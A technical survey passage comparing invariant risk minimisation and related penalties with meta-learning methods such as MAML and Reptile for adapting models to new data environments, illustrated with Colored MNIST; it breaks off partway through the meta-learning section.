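# Meta-learning for adapting to new environments from few samples, compared with invariance-based training

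## Predicting in a new environment with a few of its examples

Invariance-based training and meta-learning both address the drop in accuracy that often occurs when a model trained on data from several sources has to predict on data from a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites medical systems that fail to carry over from one hospital to other health centres, and self-driving systems that struggle when the light or the weather changes. Invariance-based training restricts the model to features whose relation to the answer is the same in every source. Meta-learning trains the model across many sources so that it does well after adapting to a small sample from a new one.

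Invariance-based training needs no data from the new environment, but it discards information. Meta-learning can keep that information if a few examples from the new environment are available and the model does not infer the wrong pattern from them.

### Environments and risk

An environment is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a user or a camera. Papers also say domain, group or task. Formally, an environment $e$ is a probability distribution $P^e(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ (a scan, say) and labels $Y$ (the diagnosis). A predictor $f$ turns an input into a guess at the label, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad the guess is. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

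$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate.

The ordinary way to train on several environments is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the examples and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, write this as minimising $\sum_e P(e)\,R^e(f)$, where $P(e)$ is the share of the data from environment $e$ and $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of predictor $f$ there. Pooling discards the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, observe that the field habitually discards this information. The handwritten digits behind MNIST, a standard image dataset, came from different writers working under different conditions, and the dataset's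 makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. Shuffling makes the test easier and hides the differences between writers.

The target environment is the new one, absent from training, in which the model must predict. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the risk there into two parts. If $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the target, then

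$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. Collecting more data from the old environments gives a better estimate of $R_P$. It need not do anything for $\Delta$. Nor can any method bound $\Delta$ without an assumption about how the target relates to the training environments, since the labels in the target could otherwise follow any rule at all.

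A predictor in this setting can be judged by its worst case or by its performance in the one target environment, and much of the disagreement between the approaches comes from confusing these two standards. The worst case is $\max_e R^e(f)$, the highest risk over all the environments that might turn up, which Arjovsky and colleagues set out to minimise. The natural measure of performance in the target is excess risk, which is how much the predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the best predictor in its class for that environment. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that a few labelled examples from a fixed target change the standard from the worst case to the single target, and that robustness to the worst case can then reduce accuracy.

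### What can change between environments

Zhao sorts the usual changes by what changes and what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while the relation from input to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. For example, a new scanner produces grainier images, but a radiologist would still give the same diagnosis for the same image. Covariate shift can still cause problems if some of the target's inputs fall in a region where the training environments have no data. Two possible targets could then agree with every training example but have opposite labels in that region, so no learner that relies on the training data alone is guaranteed to do well in both.

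Under label shift, the label frequencies $P(Y)$ change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. For example, a sign on a scan might appear in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where a fifth of patients are ill, a patient with the sign has a 69% probability of being ill. In a screening programme where one in a hundred is ill, the probability is 8%. The correct prediction for the same image may therefore differ between the two settings, even though the disease and the scanner are the same.

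Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between input and label. Suppose one hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the scanner leaves a mark in the corner of the image. The mark predicts illness at that hospital, but it predicts nothing at a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, and it predicts health at one that uses them only for routine check-ups.

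The portable scanner's mark is an unstable feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes between environments. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines the distinction in terms of probabilities: a feature $X_S$ is stable if $P(Y \mid X_S)$ does not depend on the environment, and $X_U$ is unstable if $P(Y \mid X_U)$ does. Much of the literature calls unstable features "spurious", which is a little unfortunate because the mark may be excellent evidence within any one hospital. The problem arises when a model applies one hospital's rule for reading the mark to another hospital.

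Researchers compare methods on image datasets such as the seven that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled into a test suite called DomainBed. By their account, the environments in six of these datasets differ in what the images look like (photographs versus sketches, or one camera site versus another) but probably not in how images map to labels. The mapping changes only in Colored MNIST. A method designed to handle unstable features therefore has little opportunity to help on most of the suite.

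### How much of the target a method can use

Methods also differ in what they receive from the target, and here the names multiply.

At one extreme, a method receives no examples from the new environment in advance. It trains on labelled data from the training environments, then predicts for each target input as it arrives. This setting is called domain generalisation, and it is the usual one for invariance-based training. A hospital is in this setting when it first uses a diagnostic model trained on data from other hospitals.

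A method may receive unlabelled samples from the target environment, such as a batch of a new hospital's scans without their diagnoses. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) distinguishes several versions of this setting by when the samples arrive. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they are available during training. In source-free adaptation, the model can adapt to the whole unlabelled target set, while in test-time adaptation it receives samples only as they come in for prediction.

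Finally, a method may receive K labelled target samples. This is usually called few-shot learning, and an "N-way K-shot" problem has N classes with K labelled examples of each. Kostin and colleagues call the same setting supervised domain adaptation. K is small because labelling takes someone's time, such as a radiologist's in the hospital case.

It is easy to give a method access to unlabelled target samples without noticing. This happens whenever its prediction for one input also depends on other unlabelled inputs from the target. In *TaskNorm*, Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020) found that many published meta-learning results rely on such access through batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance over a batch of examples. The reference version of MAML, the best-known meta-learning algorithm, computes these statistics over all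 the inputs for which it must predict, so it uses unlabelled target samples as well as its labelled ones. When Bronskill and colleagues gave MAML fixed statistics from training instead, its accuracy fell to chance. Many later methods copied the reference version's normalisation, and few papers say so.

Other comparisons openly give different methods different levels of access. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) reports that models which adapt to unlabelled target inputs consistently beat ERM and other methods that do not adapt. Gupta and colleagues likewise compare ERM, which gets only the current input, with their own method, which also gets earlier unlabelled inputs from the target environment. These results are good evidence that the extra inputs help, but weaker evidence about which training method makes better use of the same information.

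Leakage occurs when a method nominally has no access to the target data but the researchers do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts even looking over the target data by eye before choosing a setting. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that choosing settings by accuracy in the target environment, rather than on held-out training data, added between 0.07 and 1.26 percentage points on two large image datasets. The top of that range is comparable to the margins of 0.8 to 2 points by which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed that carefully tuned ERM beat the best earlier published results on four datasets.

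Pretraining is a less clear case. Yu and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects as art, clipart, product pictures and photographs. Training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy in the environments held out of training. Training the whole network gave 65.5%, so learning more from the training environments slightly reduced accuracy. When the network was instead pretrained on images without their labels, training only the last layer gave 43.4% and training the whole network gave 57.3%. Much of the accuracy in the first experiment therefore came from ImageNet. This matters to anyone testing whether a method generalises from its training environments, but not to a hospital that just wants good predictions.

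### Colored MNIST

The standard illustration of an unstable feature's effect is a small artificial dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built to make the effect easy to compute. They start from MNIST's grey images of handwritten digits and give each a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip the labels of a random 25% of the images. Last, they colour each image red or green so that colour agrees with the final label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment, which is the target.

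Three simple rules show the range of what a model could do here. The shape rule predicts the label from the digit's shape and ignores colour. It is wrong on exactly the examples whose labels were flipped, so it scores 75% in every environment. The training colour rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, following the correlation in the training data. The reversed colour rule does the opposite.

| Rule | Training environment, 90% agreement | Training environment, 80% agreement | Target, 10% agreement |
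|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Training colour rule | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Reversed colour rule | 10% | 20% | 90% |

ERM learns to predict from colour. With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, the colour rule averages 85% accuracy and the shape rule 75%. Combining the two features does not improve on colour alone. The odds that colour is right are 9 to 1 in one environment and 4 to 1 in the other, compared with 3 to 1 for shape, so colour is the better bet whenever the two disagree. The neural network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% on the training environments, slightly above 85%, presumably because it memorised some of the flipped labels. In the target environment it reached 17.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

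The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that it predicts the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, while shape predicts it equally well in both. A method that keeps track of environments can use that difference to discard colour. This is the idea behind invariant risk minimisation, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside the dataset.

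Discarding colour is the safer choice in the worst case, because the shape rule scores 75% whatever the agreement rate in a new environment, whereas the training colour rule can fall to zero. In this target, however, the reversed colour rule scores 90%, and the same argument about odds shows that no combination of shape and colour can beat it. The shape rule therefore has an excess risk of 15 percentage points, compared with 80 for the training colour rule. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows across a range of targets that a predictor that ignores colour is less accurate than it could be wherever colour, read the right way round, is informative enough. In this example, colour beats shape when the agreement rate is above 75% or below 25%, and between those values the invariant shape rule is also the most accurate.

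The value of a target sample depends on what it reveals about colour. With no target data, a method can't tell which label each colour predicts, so relying on shape is sensible. Unlabelled images provide some evidence, because the relationship between colour and digit also reverses in the target. Red images are digits from 5 to 9, and green images digits from 0 to 4, about 70% and 65% of the time in the two training environments but only 30% of the time in the target. Labelled images provide more direct evidence, since nine out of ten contradict the training colour rule. The number of labels a method needs before it can safely switch rules depends on the difference in accuracy between the rules.

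On this dataset, invariance-based training is meant to guarantee 75% accuracy, while adaptation is meant to reach 90%, at the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from a small sample. Meta-learning may not reach 90%, because red goes with the same label in both training environments, so nothing in them would teach a model to relearn the direction of the colour rule. The general questions are when a few examples from the target environment make a model more accurate than one that relies on invariant features alone, and whether plain fine-tuning on those examples works as well as meta-learning.

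## Training for features that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation and related methods grew out of research on causation. If the process that produces a label stays the same while its surroundings change, a rule that predicts the label from its direct causes stays valid. To look for these causes, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, searched data from several environments for sets of variables whose relation to the label did not change, and treated those sets as candidates for the causes.

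### Predicting from causes

Peters and colleagues assume that some subset $S^*$ of the inputs determines the label up to noise:

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e).$$

The function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the inputs in $S^*$. The inputs can have any distribution. The direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces $Y$, but indirect causes may violate it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, and blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke. If a hospital switches to a weaker version, the relation between taking the drug and having a stroke changes, but the relation between blood pressure and stroke stays the same.

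Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, fits a regression on every subset of the inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then $S^*$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ passes, every variable kept belongs to it, so the procedure includes a false cause with probability at most $\alpha$. However, it can easily miss true causes. Given data from a single environment, for example, even the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns nothing.

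This does not carry over to images. The number of subsets doubles with each extra input, and each input must be a plausible cause, but no single pixel causes a diagnosis. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learned features instead of selecting variables.

### The two-level objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor into a feature extractor $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues then pose the problem

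$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The outer level is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The inner level adds the constraint that a single classifier must be the best possible for these features in each training environment separately. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the average label given the features, so the constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ to be the same in all environments wherever their features overlap.

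An example from the same paper shows what the constraint excludes. Let $X_1$ be noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. $X_1$ is then a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect, and the environments differ only in $\sigma^2$. Regressing $Y$ on both inputs gives coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$. The weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$, so no single classifier that uses both inputs is optimal in both environments. Regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any $\sigma^2$. Invariant causal prediction would reject even this correct rule, because the size of its errors changes with $\sigma^2$. IRM accepts it, because the average label for a given $X_1$ does not change.

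### From IRM to IRMv1

Solving the two-level problem exactly requires finding the best classifier for each environment again every time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version in a few steps.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* first turns the constraint into a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The penalty uses the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which for a convex loss is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. The distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier is a less suitable measure. If $\Phi$ multiplies $X_2$ by a small number $c$, the best classifier compensates with a coefficient that grows as $c$ shrinks, so this distance grows without bound as $c$ approaches 0, the value that training is supposed to reach. The gradient varies smoothly with $c$.

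There is also a loophole to close. Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the penalty, so training could drive the penalty to zero without learning anything. Fixing $w$ removes the loophole. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the fixed classifier can be the single number 1: a predictor $v$ satisfies the constraint for some choice of features if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment, and that expression is the derivative of $R^e(w \cdot v)$ with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. The result is IRMv1:

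$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction directly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is positive if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$.

Colored MNIST gives an example if label, shape and colour are each coded as $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is half the squared error. For a predictor that outputs $c$ times the colour, the derivative is $c^2 - c\,m_e$, where $m_e$ is the average product of colour and label, which is 0.8 in the environment with 90% agreement and 0.6 in the one with 80%. Only $c=0$ makes the derivative zero in both environments. For example, $c=0.7$ gives $-0.07$ in the first and $+0.07$ in the second. If the predictor uses shape instead, the average product with the label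 is 0.5 in both environments, so $c=0.5$ makes both derivatives zero.

### IRM against ERM on Colored MNIST

The original experiment gave these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Training | Training environments | Target environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovers most of the accuracy a model gains when colour is removed from its images. But the comparison favours IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings by accuracy across the training and target environments together, and ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues ran 100 random settings of each method with squared loss, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in the target, but the settings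 that looked best on the training environments gave a higher target loss than predicting zero for every image. On DomainBed's version of the dataset, both methods score about 52% when settings are chosen on the training environments. The 66.9% therefore shows that the penalty can remove colour, but not that a user without target data would find settings that achieve this.

### Holding risks or feature distributions equal

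A simpler penalty compares the risks themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose V-REx, which minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

On Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a total error of 0.30 across the two training environments, compared with 0.50 for the shape rule. However, the variance of its error rates is 0.0025, while the shape rule's is zero. With error rate as the risk, V-REx prefers the shape rule once $\beta$ exceeds 80. $\beta$ has to be this large because the two environments are so similar.

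The name "extrapolation" comes from a related method that minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. Colored MNIST's target environment is one such weighted sum, 8 times the environment with 80% agreement minus 7 times the one with 90%. Applying the same weights to the colour rule's error rates gives $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$, its actual error in the target. With IRM's settings, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the target and the related method 66.1%, so neither differs much from IRM.

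The methods do differ when something else also changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues built variants of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or the shades of colour also varied. When the variation was strong, IRM did not exceed 50% accuracy with any of 340 random settings, whereas V-REx did with 2% to 24% of them, depending on the variant. IRM has the advantage when some environments have noisier labels than others, because V-REx can then equalise the risks only by predicting worse than it could in the cleaner environments. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) slightly modify the variance penalty to give it a firmer theoretical basis, and show that the modified penalty finds an invariant predictor under certain conditions.

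An older family of methods matches the distribution of the features, $P(\Phi(X))$, across environments. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) does this by training an extra classifier to predict the environment from the features. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) places a layer between the features and this classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so training changes the features to make the environment harder to predict. A separate label classifier keeps the features useful for predicting labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the aim as features that are "domain-invariant and discriminative at the same time".

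MMD and CORAL need no extra classifier. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) uses a kernel to map the features into a richer space, where their averages also reflect the shape of the distribution, and penalises the distance between the environments' averages. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between the environments' feature covariance matrices.

Matching feature distributions doesn't require labels from every environment, so these methods are popular for adapting to unlabelled target samples. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Norman and Meir (2025) also match feature distributions to extend IRM to entirely unlabelled data. Their linear method for two environments uses as features the directions of greatest variance among those in which the environments' covariance matrices agree.

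But a feature can have a stable distribution and an unstable relation to the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, about half the images are red in every environment, so a model that uses only colour already satisfies the matching criteria of DANN, MMD and CORAL. Matching the features separately for each label, $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$, would penalise the use of colour, because the share of red images within each label differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that this could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but add that it would fail if the mix of digits also changed.

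Matching can also spoil a good predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source in which half the labels are positive and a target in which 90% are. Identical feature distributions force the model to predict "positive" equally often in both. If it does so half the time, its target accuracy cannot exceed 60%. (They give a ceiling of 20%, but a model that is right on all its positive predictions and on the 10% of true negatives reaches 60%.)

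| Method | What it holds equal across environments | When a sound predictor fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Distribution of the label given the chosen inputs | Label noise differs |
| IRM | Average label given the features | An unobserved cause differs in frequency |
| V-REx | Risk | Label noise differs |
| DANN, MMD, CORAL | Distribution of the features, or part of it | Label frequencies differ |

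### The guarantee for the worst case

The argument for discarding unstable features is about the worst environment that might occur. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, a new environment could set $X_2$ to a million. Any predictor that gives $X_2$ weight would then make a very large error, while one that uses $X_1$ as its prediction of $Y$ would be off only by the noise in $Y$. Arjovsky and colleagues state the general result for environments that may change the inputs in any way but leave the average label given its direct causes unchanged and keep the label noise within a limit. Across such environments, a predictor achieves the lowest possible worst-case risk if and only if it uses the direct causes alone.

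Minimising the highest risk among the training environments doesn't provide this protection. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's highest training error is 20%, lower than the shape rule's 25%, so this approach also learns colour. Krueger and colleagues measured its accuracy in the target environment at 22.3%.

The guarantee's relevance depends on which environments it covers. If colour never agreed with the label in fewer than 80% of images, the colour rule would do better in the worst case as well as on average. An invariant predictor's loss can also vary between environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors, one with a loss of 0.47 everywhere and one with a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, whose loss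 elsewhere can approach 0.50. The difference is small in this case, but it couldn't be detected from the training data.

### Too few environments

The guarantee applies to an invariant predictor, and IRM may not find one. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study data in which each label produces some invariant features and $d_e$ unstable ones whose means differ between environments, all with Gaussian noise. They assume unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments, so any failure comes from the objective, not from sampling error.

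When the inputs are a linear function of these features, and the environments are not degenerate, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$. A weighted sum of the unstable features is itself a feature, and its best coefficient in environment $e$ is proportional to its mean there divided by its variance. Making that ratio equal in all environments imposes one equation per environment, and there are $d_e$ weights to adjust. If there are no more environments than weights, a solution exists. The combined feature then satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the training risk, because it carries extra information about the label, so IRM selects it over the invariant predictor. With ten hospitals and twenty unstable features, some combination of features such as scanner marks and ward codes will look invariant in all ten hospitals. Colored MNIST has one unstable feature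 and two environments, which just meets the condition.

Nonlinear models can fail even more badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features when an input is close to the training data, and all features otherwise. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, yet in a sufficiently different environment it makes almost the same predictions as ERM. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it is wrong nearly every time. The same constructions show that penalties on the variance of the risks can fail too. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such predictors exist and score well on the objective, but not that ordinary training would find them.

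Kamath and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for the exact IRM objective. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, and the distribution depends smoothly enough on some underlying quantities (as Colored MNIST's does on the agreement rate), then almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. For the practical version of IRM, their proof requires a continuum of training environments.

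### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the loss, a weaker condition than invariance. Kamath and colleagues show the consequence in a simplified Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape now agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the target environment. The table gives half the squared error for the exact solution of each objective. IRMv1 approaches the solution labelled "IRM, scalar classifier" as $\lambda$ grows.

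| Objective | Training, 80% agreement | Training, 75% agreement | Target, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scalar classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The scalar version relies on colour more than ERM does. Its output has size 0.96 when colour and shape agree and 0.29 when they disagree, whereas an invariant predictor's would be 0.8 in both cases. In the first training environment, it is slightly overconfident when they agree and underconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel, so rescaling all the outputs doesn't improve the predictor. Adding more environments of this kind doesn't help, because the condition that rescaling brings no improvement is linear in colour's agreement rate, so a predictor that satisfies it at two rates satisfies it at all of them.

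All three predictors in this example give the same yes-or-no answers, which follow shape, so the damage is to the model's confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained standard neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. The example still shows that a low penalty is poor evidence of invariance, which matters most to a user who has no target data to test the model on.

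Small samples can cause the opposite problem, where the exact constraint rules out every useful predictor. In one example, IRM would find the shape rule from three training environments, but shifting their agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, leaves the scalar version with no solution except predicting zero. IRMv1 can tolerate such errors if $\lambda$ is not too large, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

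### Unobserved causes

If the mechanism that produces a label is the same in every environment, the label's relation to all its direct causes together is also the same, but its relation to only some of them may change. Suppose exposure to a certain dust makes 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers ill, and a model receives data on dust but not on smoking. In a town where half of the exposed people smoke, 25% of the exposed people fall ill. In a town where a fifth smoke, 16% do. Dust causes the illness in the same way in both towns, but its relation to the label differs, so a method that requires invariance may discard it. For the same reason, the theorems showing that V-REx recovers the causes assume that the inputs include all of them.

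IRM can work even when some variables are hidden. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations in which a ten-dimensional hidden variable influenced both the inputs and the label, and IRM estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction. IRM relies on the average label given the available features staying the same across environments. When causes are missing, the causal mechanism alone no longer ensures this.

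### Recent repairs

Two repairs from 2025 address weaknesses in the IRMv1 penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) starts from the bound that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. V-REx has the same problem, because risks that are all zero have no variance. Norman and Meir cite a related 2022 theorem by Wald and colleagues, which states that models that fit their training data exactly cannot be invariant.

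Yoshida and Slavakis replace the squared average gradient with the average squared gradient, $\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_w \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X), Y)|^2\big]$. This quantity is linear in the data distribution, so they can extrapolate it beyond the training environments, as Krueger and colleagues do with risk. They report better accuracy and calibration than earlier IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. On Colored MNIST, however, the shape rule's penalty is zero under IRMv1 but positive under this method, because every mislabelled image contributes its own gradient. If label noise differed between environments, the new penalty would differ too, and the method would presumably share V-REx's weakness.

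In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) make the penalty weight $\lambda$ a learned function of the feature extractor. Training adjusts one set of parameters to make the penalty as large as possible, and adjusts the feature extractor to keep the total loss low. They report that this beats a fixed weight in most of their experiments.

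Neither repair removes the need for varied environments. Increasing the penalty weight cannot exclude a predictor whose gradient penalty is already zero, as it is for the combined feature of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Extrapolation only magnifies differences that the training environments already contain, so it cannot reveal an unstable feature that behaves identically in all of them.

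## Learning to adapt from a few labelled examples

An invariant predictor ignores the portable scanner's mark in every hospital, even where a few diagnosed scans would show how the mark relates to the diagnosis. Meta-learning trains a model to adapt using those few scans. Meta-learning methods differ mainly in how much of the adaptation procedure they learn rather than fix in advance, which affects how they behave in environments unlike those in training.

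### One training episode

Training proceeds in rounds called episodes. With hospitals as the environments, each episode has five steps:

1. Choose a training hospital $e$.
2. Draw a small support set $S_e$ of its diagnosed scans, perhaps ten, and a separate query set $Q_e$ of other diagnosed scans from the same hospital.
3. Adapt the model to the support set. This is the inner loop.
4. Compute the adapted model's loss on the query set.
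5. Adjust the shared parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss, then start again with another hospital. This is the outer loop.

If $A(\theta, S)$ is the predictor that results from adapting to $S$, and $L_D(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on a dataset $D$, the outer loop minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{S_e,\,Q_e}\big[L_{Q_e}(A(\theta, S_e))\big].$$

ERM minimises the same expression without the adaptation. In the target environment, the labelled samples replace the support set, and $\theta$ stays fixed.

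Researchers developed most of these methods on image benchmarks where the classes change from episode to episode. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and miniImageNet contains photographs of 100 kinds of object. Each episode uses a few classes, numbered arbitrarily, so the model might have to tell apart dogs, cats, frogs, cupcakes and phones in one episode and five other classes in the next. Hospitals share the classes "ill" and "healthy", but their data differ. The same training procedure applies to both cases, but a method that learns new classes quickly may not work equally well on familiar classes in unfamiliar data.

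### Separate support and query sets

A model can score perfectly on its support set by memorising it. If step 4 reused the ten scans from step 3, a model that stored each scan with its diagnosis would have zero loss, so training would not push it to learn anything that helps with new patients. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), Nichol, Achiam and Schulman compare using fresh examples to cross-validation, which tests a model on data it was not fitted to.

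*How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) makes the argument precise for a simple case in which each environment has its own linear rule. The inner loop fits a rule while penalising its distance from a common centre, and the outer loop learns the centre. The expected training loss equals the expected loss in a new environment if the two loops use separate examples, but the two losses can differ if the loops share examples. The paper constructs a case where, with shared examples, the outer loop learns the wrong centre even from unlimited environments.

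They also find an exception when every environment follows a linear rule without noise. In that case, both versions find the right centre, but the version that uses every example for both purposes estimates it more accurately, because splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each step.

The split matters more when the outer loop learns features. *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning* (Saunshi, Gupta and Hu, 2021) studies inputs with $d$ dimensions, of which only $k$ directions affect the label. Training with a split finds those directions, so a new environment needs a number of labels proportional to $k$. Training without a split can leave all $d$ directions in the features, because extra directions only make the support set easier to fit. A new environment may then need a number proportional to $d$.

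In their image experiments, Bai and colleagues got better results without the split, while Saunshi and colleagues got better results with it. The difference between their theoretical settings does not obviously explain this. The split is still the safer choice for a network that learns its own features, because memorisation is easy without it.

### Gradient steps

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) adapts by ordinary gradient descent, and its outer loop learns the weights from which the descent starts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. With one inner step of size $\alpha$, the adapted weights for environment $e$ are

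$$\theta'_e = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_e}(\theta).$$

The outer loop then moves the starting weights, with its own step size $\beta$, to reduce the query loss of the adapted weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_e L_{Q_e}(\theta'_e).$$

Since $\theta'_e$ depends on $\theta$, the chain rule makes each environment's contribution to this gradient

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_{S_e}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_{Q_e}(\theta'_e).$$

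The right-hand factor is the gradient at the adapted weights. The bracket measures how the result of the inner step changes with the starting point. It contains second derivatives, which make MAML slow to train.

First-order MAML (FOMAML) leaves the second derivatives out of MAML's gradient, which lowered accuracy little or not at all in tests by Finn and colleagues. On miniImageNet with five classes and one labelled example per class, FOMAML reached 48.1% accuracy and MAML 48.7%. With five examples per class, both reached about 63%. Finn and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks are nearly linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero.

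Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues proposed, is simpler still. It takes several gradient steps on one environment's data to reach weights $\tilde\theta_e$, then moves the starting point part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\tilde\theta_e - \theta).$$

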